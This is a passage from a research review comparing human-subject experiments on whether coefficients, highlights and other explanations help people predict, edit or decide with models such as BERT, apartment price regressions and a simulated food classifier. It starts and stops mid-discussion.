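The BERT groups provide better evidence that results on the two tasks can differ. One group had no explanation. Two others saw highlights that explained one output at a time, produced by LIME for one group and by integrated gradients for the other. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank starting point to the actual review.

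For the last two groups, Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fitted a linear surrogate model to BERT's predictions on them. The surrogate's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of these reviews. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's coefficients, and the other also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest coefficients in each direction.

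| BERT | Correct predictions | Flipped, training | Flipped, test | Confidence removed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Surrogate coefficients | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Surrogate coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

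People who had studied the word list flipped 31.6% of BERT's answers at test, compared with 12.4% for people with no explanation. The difference estimated by the regression is 18.7 points, with an interval of 10.8 to 26.6. That interval would have to be more than twice as wide to include zero, so a more cautious analysis would probably still find an effect. But the same people were no better at predicting BERT's answers. The estimated difference there is −1.7 points, and the upper end of the interval is only 3.6.

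The finer scale can't explain this result, because flipping an answer and guessing one are both scored yes or no. The late start to learning doesn't explain it either. If the list helped only in the second half, the average would show half of its benefit, but doubling the top of the interval for prediction gives about 7 points, which is still below the bottom of the interval for flips.

The likely explanation is that a list of 40 words is enough for editing but not for predicting. A typical review contains some words from each side of the list and many more that are not on it, and predicting the model's answer requires knowing their combined effect. To change the answer, a participant can add a word from the "genuine" side and keep it if the model's confidence moves. Participants did use the list this way. At test, when they could no longer see it, about 18% of the words they inserted and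 17% of the words they deleted had been on it.

The list also showed people words they could add to the review, while highlights mostly helped them choose words to delete, because highlights mark only words already there. Highlights from the surrogate's coefficients alone increased flips by 7.3 points (interval −0.8 to 15.4), which is promising but inconclusive.

Arora and colleagues never tested a word list with the logistic model. Such a list would have shown the model's largest coefficients, which is close to what people mean when they say that publishing the coefficients makes a linear model interpretable. The weak result for the logistic model therefore applies only to highlights that people saw on twenty training reviews. How well they would have done with a list of coefficients is unknown.

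People in the LIME group noticed the highlights, since 67% of their first substitutions replaced a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth, the highest share of any group. But they edited no better than people without an explanation, even while the highlights were visible. So highlighting words and encouraging people to change them isn't enough if the words don't matter to the model. However, no group received a list of 40 random words, so we can't rule out that having any list to work through would have helped a little.

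### How people use weights

Rawshan and colleagues looked more closely at what people do with coefficients, which they call factors or weights. They first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with two small neural networks, one that classified wines by their chemistry and one that classified mushrooms by their physical features. They called the answers Type 1 and Type 2 to keep the students from using what they knew about wine and mushrooms.

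The students saw the value of each feature, with a bar showing whether it was low or high. They also saw an explanation, either a small decision tree or a set of weights. The weights came from a logistic surrogate, which predicted Type 2 if its weighted sum was above zero and Type 1 if it was below.

When predicting the network's answer with weights, some students used what Rawshan and colleagues call *approximate calculation*. They multiplied values by weights, ignored the small products and roughly added up the large ones. They only needed to know whether the total was positive or negative, so precision mattered mainly when the total was near zero. One student said these cases were hard to decide.

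Other students avoided the multiplication by using a strategy called *feature attribution*. They remembered which way each feature pushed the answer and used the bars to judge how strongly. If mushroom width had a negative weight and the width bar was long, they counted that towards Type 1. They adjusted how important they thought each feature was when they saw the network's answers. One student decided after some feedback that sulphates contributed more than he or she had thought.

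Both strategies work best when the features agree. Rawshan and colleagues express this as a ratio:

clarity = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute sizes

Each contribution is a weight times a value. If the contributions are +5 and +4, their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values is 9/9 = 1, so the answer is obvious. If they are +5 and −4, this ratio is 1/9 ≈ 0.11, and a small mistake about either contribution can reverse the answer.

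For the editing task, students had to choose one feature and change it just enough to get the opposite answer. Those who used *inverse calculation* worked out the total, chose a feature with a large weight, and divided:

change needed = −(total / weight)

They then went slightly further in the same direction to get the total past zero. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for mushroom height. The formula gives −290/90 ≈ −3.2, so the student proposed reducing the height by 4, which brings the total to 290 − 360 = −70.

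The formula sometimes requires a larger change than a feature's range allows. The instructions gave the wines' alcohol content as ranging from 9.3% to 12.0%, so it can change by at most 2.7 percentage points. If its weight were 1, that change could bring a total of 2 below zero but not a total of 4. One student ran into this problem, moving alcohol to its minimum before realizing that its weight was too small.

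In *inverse feature attribution*, students moved an influential feature until they felt the answer should change, without doing the division. This still worked when the weights were hidden, but nobody managed inverse calculation from memory. Some students repeated a change they had made earlier, which Rawshan and colleagues call the *availability heuristic*. Repeating a change takes little effort, but a change that flips one case may be too small for another or go in the wrong direction.

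### Predicting and editing with wines and mushrooms

For the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online. Each participant worked with one explanation format: weights, a decision tree, or a hybrid in which the format varied from case to case. They made 40 predictions and saw the network's answer after each one. Then they made 40 edits without finding out whether any had worked. In each session, participants could see the explanation for some cases but not others.

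People given weights predicted the network's answer for 72.3% of the wines when the weights were hidden and 65.6% of the mushrooms when they were visible. The corresponding figures for people given a decision tree were 63.9% and 78.7%. For the wines, people with weights flipped the network's answer in 43.6% of edits, compared with 26.8% for people with the tree. For the mushrooms, editing accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. Whether participants saw three weights or six made no significant difference to either task.

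Rawshan and colleagues conclude that editing is inherently harder than prediction because people must reason backwards from the answer they want. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures, 72.3% for prediction and 43.6% for editing, can't establish it. The network answered Type 1 for half the cases and Type 2 for the rest, so guessing would produce 50% correct predictions. There is no equivalent figure for editing, but it is probably well below 50%, because a random edit can pick a feature that matters too little, move it the wrong way or not move it far enough. If random edits worked 20% of the time, 43.6% would be a good result, and arguably more impressive than 72.3% for prediction.

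Editing also always came second, after people had seen the network's answers to 40 cases. That practice should have helped their editing, but tiredness could have hurt it. Rawshan and colleagues chose this order so that people would understand the network before trying to change its answers, and they acknowledge that it may have affected the results. They could have measured the effect by reversing the order for half the participants.

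A more serious problem is that participants saw the surrogate's weights, but the researchers scored their edits against the network. The researchers had picked cases so that the two models agreed on 90% of them, but this applied only to the cases before editing. A participant who follows the instruction to make the smallest change that works will move a case just past the surrogate's threshold. If the network's threshold is slightly further away, the edit fails even though the participant used the weights perfectly, whereas carelessly pushing the slider all the way to the end might have succeeded.

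Rawshan and colleagues provide evidence of this from CoXAM, a computer model of a person using explanations. It simulates someone who recalls weights imperfectly, chooses among the strategies above, and trades off accuracy against the time each strategy takes. When simulated users edited mushrooms by inverse calculation with the weights visible, 70% of their edits flipped the surrogate's prediction but only 49% flipped the network's. For wines, the figures were 57% and 47%. The gap on wines was larger for simulated users who relied on the decision tree, at 61% and 33%. Making larger changes than the explanation called for improved the success rate. The human participants were unlikely to discover this because they had no feedback on their edits.

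The simulations depend on how accurately CoXAM represents people's thinking. After Rawshan and colleagues fitted it to each participant, it matched average prediction accuracy in the different conditions to within about 2 percentage points, and editing accuracy to within about 5.5 points. This is an easier test than predicting new answers, because they had fitted CoXAM to the same answers it reproduced. Its estimates of which strategy works best are therefore tentative. On wines, simulated users predicted 73% of answers correctly with feature attribution and 48% with approximate calculation. On mushrooms, approximate calculation did better, with 63% correct compared with 53% for feature attribution.

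The results also describe only a little over half of the people who tried to take part, because another 300 failed the comprehension questions. These questions covered what the bars meant and whether the explanation always matched the network. The participants presumably understood that the explanation might not match, but they couldn't tell from that which edits would fail.

The experiment also did not show how much the weights helped. Everyone had an explanation in some trials, so people could remember the weights even when they were hidden. People given weights predicted about as accurately when the weights were hidden as when they were visible. Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that people had memorized what they needed. But people also saw the network's correct answer after every prediction, and may have learned from these answers while paying little attention to the weights.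 A group that never saw an explanation would have distinguished these possibilities. Arora and colleagues included such a group for both of their models.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Arora and colleagues favor editing because it was better at detecting the effect of an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues call editing harder because people succeeded at it less often. In the hotel study, too, people with coefficients correctly guessed 54.5% of the logistic model's answers but flipped only 16.0% of them at test. These claims are compatible because a task that few people succeed at can still be a sensitive test if people who have seen the coefficients succeed much more often than those who haven't.

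The two editing tasks also required different knowledge:

| | Arora and colleagues | *Rules or Weights?* |
|---|---|---|
| What people could change | Most of the wording | One feature |
| Feedback while editing | Live confidence | None |
| Attempts | As many as fit into three minutes | One answer per case |
| Goal | Lower the confidence, and flip the answer if possible | Flip the answer with the smallest change |
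| Credit for partial success | Yes, in points of confidence | No |

In the hotel study, participants only needed to know which way a word pushed the answer, because they could see how much difference each change made and keep making changes. In the wine and mushroom study, they also needed to know how far the total was from zero and how large the weight was. The screen showed only the network's answer, Type 1 or Type 2, so anyone who wanted to calculate the right change had to do most of the prediction task first. Editing the apartment model was easier in this respect, because a participant who knew its current valuation could ignore the intercept.

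Live feedback makes editing more like using ordinary software, where people can often try something and see what happens. It also makes the score harder to interpret, since a patient participant can make progress by trial and error without knowing anything about the coefficients. Comparing groups that all have feedback reduces this problem. But the benefit of the word list may depend on testing the words one at a time, and Arora and colleagues had no group that edited without feedback. A borrower who applies for a loan once and waits weeks for an answer is more like Rawshan and colleagues' participants.

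Editing is not always more sensitive than prediction to differences between explanations. For the wines, weights had an advantage over the decision tree of about 17 points in editing and 8 points in predicting from memory. For the mushrooms, the tree led by 13 points in prediction when the explanations were visible, but editing showed no significant difference.

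## Experiments that set a prediction task and a decision task on the same model

Most people who use a model want to judge something about the world, so it matters whether predicting the model's output well also helps them do that. Testing this requires setting both tasks on the same model. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, seeing two coefficients made people much better at predicting the model but no better at judging prices. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated food classifier and found that people preferred one kind of explanation in the prediction task and another in the decision task, but their participants never saw coefficients.

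### How the apartment experiments worked

In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned about 250 to each of five groups. Four groups were given a model, which was either clear or a black box and used either two or eight features. The fifth group estimated prices without a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so people with a two-feature model saw facts that the model didn't use, such as the number of bedrooms.

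To make all four models give the same outputs, the researchers reused the two-feature model's intercept and its coefficients for bathrooms and square feet in the eight-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They also rounded every output to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded outputs agreed. For a 925-square-foot apartment, the two-feature formula gives $1,015,000 and the eight-feature formula gives $957,560, but every group saw $1.0 million.

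Participants trained on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's output, estimated the price and then learned what the apartment had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's output, saw it, and estimated the price without learning the sale price. Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, which the researchers chose so that the model's errors were typical of those in the full data. Its rounded outputs ranged from $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, and were off by $180,000 on average.

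Apartments 11 and 12 had too many bathrooms, which the model overvalues at $350,000 each. Apartment 11 was a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million, but it sold for $649,000. Apartment 12 was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and all groups saw a prediction of $1.5 million. These two always came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

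### Better predictions without better decisions

People who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output best. Their average simulation error was $129,000 lower than that of people who saw eight coefficients, who did worst. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report only this gap in dollars, but their test statistics allow rough estimates of the others. By these estimates, seeing the coefficients reduced simulation error by about $75,000 for the two-feature model but increased it by about $20,000 for the eight-feature model.

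The advantage in prediction did not carry over to decisions. Among the four groups with a model, average decision error on the ordinary apartments differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. The overall test for differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). In a later analysis of the data, the group with eight coefficients had a significantly larger decision error than the other three, but the difference was small.

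All four groups were more accurate than people without a model but less accurate than the model itself. They would have been more accurate if they had copied its output for every ordinary apartment. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study where people could accept an AI's house price or give their own. They tended to make larger errors when they gave their own.

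Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people with the clear two-feature model to follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On the ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference in deviation (p = 0.5). They chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

This comparison also changes both the visibility of the coefficients and the number of features. In the appendix, which separates the two, people who saw coefficients followed the model slightly *less* closely than people who did not (p = 0.016). People with eight-feature models also followed them slightly less closely than people with two-feature models, though this difference could be due to chance. In the planned comparison, one group saw coefficients and the other had eight features, so the two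 groups followed their models about equally closely. The researchers had not registered this breakdown as a hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

### Correcting the model's mistakes

For apartment 12, which has too many bathrooms and which the model overprices at $1.5 million, people with clear models stayed closer to the model's price than people with black boxes did (p = 0.003). Those who saw two coefficients barely corrected it, giving an average price of $1.48 million. The researchers had expected clear models to help people correct such mistakes. Coefficients should be most useful for apartments with too many bathrooms, because someone who can see that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can also see why its output is too high.

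Apartment 12 was never sold, so its decision error can't be calculated. The claim that people with clear models did worse depends on the researchers' judgment that such an apartment would sell for much less than $1.5 million. That judgment seems safe, and people without a model also gave lower prices.

Apartment 11 did have a sale price, and people with clear models had a larger decision error than people with black boxes (p < 0.001). Both did worse than people who had no model. Surprisingly, deviation from the model did not differ significantly between the four groups with a model (p = 0.38). If an estimate lies between the sale price and the model's prediction, moving it closer to one moves it equally far from the other, so a difference in decision error should also appear in deviation. Only estimates outside that range can change one measure without changing the other to match. For example,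 if the model predicts $1.2 million and the apartment sold for $649,000, estimates of $1.0 million and $1.4 million both deviate from the model by $200,000, but the higher one is $400,000 further from the sale price. A large deviation therefore isn't necessarily a correction, and the researchers switched to a signed difference in their fourth experiment.

In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices and maintenance fees divided by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to predict, and people again followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box. For apartment 12, people who saw two coefficients gave an average price of $146,000, while the model predicted $150,000. Unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices therefore does not explain the disadvantage of clear models.

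People's stated confidence in the model was also a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its outputs than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

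### Weight of advice

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of influence. Someone whose final estimate is close to the model's output may have changed her mind because of the model, or may have agreed with it all along. To separate these cases, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure from research on advice-taking in their third experiment. It requires an estimate from before the participant sees the model's output (u₁) and another from afterwards (u₂):

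weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

If someone first estimates $900,000, sees the model's output of $1.3 million and changes her estimate to $1.1 million, she has moved halfway to the output, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If she starts at $1.25 million and stays there, her weight is 0, even though her final estimate is closer to the model's than in the first case. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the model's output, so the researchers left those cases out. It also ignores direction because it uses absolute values, so someone who reacts to the $1.3 million by lowering her estimate from $900,000 to $800,000 gets a weight of 0.25.

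*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that collecting an initial estimate also lets researchers work out how accurate the best possible combination of the person's estimate and the AI's would have been, and compare the final decisions with that. The same procedure works with professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made another. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's recommendation, giving slightly more weight to their own first judgment.

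It can be hard to collect initial estimates that the model hasn't influenced. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues took apartments one at a time, asking for an initial estimate, showing the model and its output, and then asking for a revised estimate. People with the clear two-feature model gave initial estimates closer to the model's output than other people did, although they had not yet seen that output (p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and were already using them.

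The pilot is some of the best evidence that people can learn coefficients and use them without being told to. Doing so probably improved their estimates too, since the model was more accurate than unaided people on ordinary apartments. But it also means that weight of advice can't be used to compare groups. For example, someone who would have said $900,000 might absorb the coefficients and say $1.2 million instead. If she then sees the model's output of $1.3 million and changes her estimate to $1.25 million, her weight of advice is 0.5. That is the same as for someone who moved from $900,000 to $1.1 million, although the model has influenced her much more.

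For the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected initial estimates for all twelve apartments before participants knew there would be a model. They analyzed the responses of 999 people. Four groups then each saw one of the same four models as before. A fifth group saw the eight-feature black box labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". The label made no significant difference to how closely people followed the predictions.

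The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.2). These groups again differed in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. In the appendix's separate analysis of these factors, coefficient visibility had a significant effect on the weight of advice (p = 0.001) and a weaker one on deviation (p = 0.04). The signs of the published test statistics imply that people who saw the coefficients followed the model more closely, the reverse of the result in the first experiment.

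In all three experiments, people followed a clear two-feature model no more closely than an eight-feature black box. Seeing coefficients could still have an effect, which may depend on whether people have already committed to their own estimate. That is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways and nobody preregistered this comparison.

In the third experiment, people with clear models also no longer did worse than people with black boxes on the unusual apartments. The two groups corrected the model's outputs by similar amounts for both apartment 11 (p = 0.34) and apartment 12 (p = 0.85).

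### Anchoring and overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the penalty in the first two experiments and its absence in the third.

One possible explanation is **anchoring**, the tendency of a number in view to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's output was still on the screen when they estimated the price. For apartment 12, people with the clear two-feature model could work out that the output would be about $1.5 million. People with black boxes apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. That mistaken guess then gave them a better starting point for estimating the apartment's price. In the third experiment, people instead saw their own earlier price estimate, which the model couldn't have influenced.

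If anchoring were the whole explanation, the prediction task would be causing the penalty in the decision task, and people who saw the coefficients but weren't asked to predict the output would show no penalty.

The other possible reason is **overload**. The coefficients may have distracted people from noticing the apartment's three bathrooms. The researchers mean visual distraction, not the burden on memory and reasoning that COGAM tried to measure. In the third experiment, people had already considered every apartment before the coefficients appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the layout.

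The third experiment can't be used to tell which of the two explanations is right, because it removed the prediction question and added an initial estimate at the same time. It also shortened the training from ten apartments to three and did not show participants the model during training.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate them. The 800 participants saw a two-feature model, either clear or black-box, and were not asked to guess its output. Half of them also saw a red message above each unusual apartment, which said that it had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. The unusual apartments were apartment 12 and an even more unusual made-up one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

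| Experiment | People | Guessed the model's output first | Estimated the price before seeing the model | Penalty for clear models on unusual apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 (lower prices) | 750 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | No | Yes | None found |
| 4, without message | 397 | No | No | Yes |
| 4, with message | 403 | No | No | None found |

Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected its output less than people with the black box, for both unusual apartments (p < 0.001 for each). They had no guess of their own on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't be the only cause of the smaller corrections. Anchoring may still have widened the gap in the first two experiments. No experiment randomly assigned some people to guess the model's output and others not to, so the effect of asking for a prediction before a decision is still unmeasured.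 Comparing the first and fourth experiments doesn't isolate that effect, because the fourth was also shorter and used fewer apartments.

With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for the overload explanation, because the message pointed out what the coefficients might have led people to miss.

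The evidence that the message had an effect is weaker for the 350-square-foot apartment. Even with the message, people who had the clear model corrected less than people who had the black box, though not significantly (p = 0.10). The difference was significant without the message, but a change in significance alone doesn't show that the message had an effect. A rough test of the change in the difference, assuming similar standard errors, gives p ≈ 0.01 for the 726-square-foot apartment and p ≈ 0.2 for the 350-square-foot one.

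A third possibility is that people noticed the three bathrooms but concluded from the coefficients that each bathroom really is worth $350,000. The message would have helped these people too, because it pointed out the layout and also told them to take it into account. Distinguishing people who missed the layout from people who saw it and trusted the formula would take eye-tracking or interviews, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no such evidence.

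In the first two experiments, people who saw only two coefficients kept their estimates for apartment 12 closest to the model's output. This fits badly with a simple version of overload. If more numbers mean more distraction, people who saw eight coefficients should have been the worst at correcting that output. Anchoring predicts the result, because people with two coefficients were also the best at guessing the output. Persuasion could explain it as well, since two coefficients are easier to follow than eight. But people with eight coefficients followed the model least on the ordinary apartments, and this general reluctance may have hidden the effect of any distraction.

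People may also not know how to interpret eight coefficients, which is a different problem from overlooking a bathroom. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated the value of houses and other things from several kinds of explanation, and the less technical participants struggled to understand the factors of a linear regression. That could explain why people with eight coefficients did worst at predicting the apartment model's output.

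### How far the apartment results reach

The four experiments are large, and their main comparisons were planned in advance. But the evidence on whether people notice the model's mistakes comes from only three apartments, two of them invented, and the model overvalued all three for the same reason. Whether someone notices extra bathrooms might not show whether they would notice a different kind of mistake.

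Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they tested only lay people, one type of model and one market, in a single short session. Real estate agents might have spotted the odd layouts regardless of what else the screen showed. The choice of features could matter too. People with a two-feature model could see that it didn't use the number of bedrooms, and might have trusted it more if they had known the other six features added almost nothing to its accuracy.

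They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for the user's own estimate before showing the model, and hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them. The fourth experiment supports warning users, at least when the warning is correct and names the problem. The third experiment is consistent with asking for an estimate first, but it changed too many other things to show that this helps. None of the experiments hid the coefficients until people asked for them.

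The researchers used the coefficients to design the unusual apartments. They could see from the formula that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, which would have been much harder to discover with a black box. They were experts looking for a weakness, whereas their participants were working through a series of apartments and had little reason to suspect one. This suggests that coefficients can help people find a model's mistakes if they know to look for them. When that should improve a decision depends on what the user knows that the model doesn't.

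A more recent experiment, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), is a little more favorable to transparency. People forecast bike demand with the help of a model. Their average error was 108.75 if they could see how the model worked and 115.90 if they could not, a difference of about 6%. The paper suggests that people learned from plots of each feature's effect and could then make better forecasts without seeing the model's output. Something similar happened in the apartment pilot, where participants saw a list of coefficients instead of plots.

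### Predicting a food classifier and deciding with its help

Buçinca and colleagues ran their prediction and decision tasks as separate studies with different participants. Both studies used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made a quarter of them wrong.

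Every participant who received the AI's explanations saw two kinds, each for twelve plates. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI had supposedly classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that it had supposedly recognized. A mistake in the explanation could reveal a mistake in the answer. For example, one list named avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. Neither kind gave coefficients, so the study applies to them only by analogy.

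In the prediction study, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with both forms of explanation, less than the 75% they would have scored by ignoring the explanations and assuming the AI was always right. However, they would then have missed all of the AI's mistakes, whereas they correctly predicted about 40% of them. They evidently used the explanations, but also made wrong predictions on many plates where the AI was correct.

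In the decision study, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, without seeing the true figure. Eighteen had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations.

| Decision study | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI's answer, no explanation | 68% |
| AI's answer with explanation | 74% |
| Example-based, AI right | 78% |
| Example-based, AI wrong | 63% |
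| Rule-based, AI right | 81% |
| Rule-based, AI wrong | 48% |

The AI clearly helped, since people without it did no better than chance. The benefit of explanations is less certain. Buçinca and colleagues report a significant difference between 68% and 74% (p = 0.02), but their test seems to treat all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people. With 19 people in the smaller group, a few unusually good or bad participants could account for much of the gap. The 74% is also no better than the 75% people would have scored by always copying the AI.

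The comparison between the two forms is more reliable, because the same 65 people used both. They did about equally well overall with both, but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). Each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each form, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### A reversal in trust and preference

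People's opinions of the explanations reversed between the two studies. In the prediction study, 58% trusted the example-based AI more and 62% preferred it. In the decision study, 65% trusted the rule-based AI more and 63% preferred it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both studies with nearly the same set-up and reported the same main results.

They suspect that the difference arises because only the prediction task forces people to make an effort. People in the prediction study rated ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. In the decision study, people may have skipped the lists and accepted the AI's answer, and the presence of a list may have made the AI seem competent.

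Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction study. The researchers think that having to talk about the explanations made these people pay closer attention to them. That is plausible, but if each person were equally likely to prefer either type of explanation, at least eight of the 11 would favor the examples about one time in nine. These participants were also mostly graduate students, unlike those in the online studies.

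Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from prediction tasks may not carry over to decision tasks. Their evidence is strongest for ratings of trust and preference. The ranking of the two forms by performance didn't reverse. They tied in the prediction study and tied overall in the decision study, where examples did better only when the AI was wrong. A designer who relied on prediction scores would therefore have missed a useful difference, but would not have picked the worse form.

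Ratings from the decision study would have been more misleading than those from the prediction study. Participants in the decision study gave higher ratings to ingredient lists, which were worse for catching the AI's mistakes, while those in the prediction study happened to favor the better form. So switching to a realistic task doesn't help much if the researcher asks people what they like instead of measuring how well they do.

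The two studies differed in more than the task. Participants in the prediction study earned $2 and saw the true fat content, while those in the decision study earned $5 and didn't see it. The explanations were also worded differently, since only those in the decision study included the AI's answer. Any of these differences could have affected people's opinions, though it is not obvious why they would reverse those opinions.

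### What prediction tasks can still screen out

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of either project. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check their analysis. *(De)Noise* (2024) reused the apartment data in an experiment where some people made their own estimates and then saw those of a linear model. It studied inconsistency between people's judgments and did not repeat the comparison of clear and black-box models.

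Researchers still use prediction tasks, and some have answered the criticism. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study with prediction accuracy as its main measure, accepts that being able to predict an AI doesn't necessarily improve decisions made with it, but calls prediction "a minimal requirement". It argues that if an explanation doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting where they can't use other knowledge, it is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice.

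The apartment experiments fit this view fairly well. The clear two-feature model passed the prediction test but didn't improve decisions, so passing the test does not ensure better decisions. The clear eight-feature model failed the test, and people who used it made the largest decision errors on ordinary apartments, so a designer who ran only the prediction task would have been right to reject that display.

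But the requirement doesn't hold for every downstream task. In the hotel-review study, a list of influential words made people much better at changing a neural network's answers without making them any better at predicting those answers. A designer who screened explanations with a prediction task would have rejected that list. Something similar could happen with decisions if the user only needs to see from the coefficients that the model overvalues bathrooms.

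## Decision studies with lay people, trained readers and professionals

Some experiments measure how well people decide without testing whether they can predict the model's output, so the results can't show whether a bad decision came from misunderstanding the model. But their participants include groups that were not in the apartment experiments, such as academic economists and analysts who review payments for fraud. Only some of these studies showed participants a model's own coefficients. The others used related kinds of feature weights, so their results apply less directly to coefficients.

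### Choosing between two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk ten pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, people picked the model that seemed likely to be more accurate on new listings. Seeing the weights should help with this, because someone who sees that a model lowers the price for every extra bedroom has a reason to doubt it, although an odd sign isn't always a mistake, as the eight-feature apartment model shows.

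The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings so that each pair would have a right answer. Participants saw each model's prediction and error for a single past listing, along with a bar chart of its most important features. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the model with the smaller error on that listing would not always be the better one.

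One group saw the coefficients of a linear model fitted with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. A second group saw those of a linear model fitted with lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A third group saw weights from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features. The control group saw random weights. Within each group, some people worked with models that used 19 numeric features, and the rest worked with models that used eight more features.

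| Weights shown | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random weights with the larger set of features did better than expected, since guessing would give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people ignored the instructions and picked the model with the smaller displayed error. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with the larger set, which almost exactly matches the control group's scores.

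With the larger set, people who saw real ridge coefficients did worse than people who saw random numbers. The coefficients may have distracted them from the displayed error, a weak but useful clue. The paper concludes that feature weights were marginally useful in this task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

However, some groups had a much harder question than others. With 19 features, the ridge models for New York and Los Angeles scored almost the same on the test listings (0.448 and 0.440), so neither was much better. With the larger feature set, the scores were 0.606 and 0.463 for ridge, but 0.648 and 0.286 for the models that SHAP explained. The SHAP group's success may therefore be due more to the large gap between its models than to SHAP. This doesn't explain why the ridge group did so badly with the larger set, where the gap between the ridge models was also substantial.

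Dinu and colleagues also found no evidence that the number of features on the chart affected people's choices. They contrast this with the apartment experiments, where people were best at predicting a two-feature model. The comparison is loose because Dinu and colleagues varied how many features the chart displayed, from 1 to 19, while the apartment experiments varied how many the model used.

### Telling people the weights of cues

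Older psychological research is more favorable to showing people weights. In a typical experiment, people judge an outcome from several cues (called features in this report) and get feedback to help them improve. Outcome feedback is the true answer after each judgment. **Cognitive feedback** is information about relationships, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome.

A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts. Task information describes how the task works, including the weights of the cues. Cognitive information describes the participant's own judgments, for example that she relies too heavily on one cue. Functional validity information describes how those judgments relate to the task. Later researchers cite the review as evidence that cognitive feedback improves performance. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues compared the three parts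 in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992). *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, a follow-up by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues with 323 undergraduates, reports that the 1992 experiment found task information to be the necessary part.

A standard formula from this research shows how knowing the weights could help. It measures achievement, which is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes. If both depend on the cues linearly, apart from unrelated random errors, then:

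achievement = G × R_e × R_s

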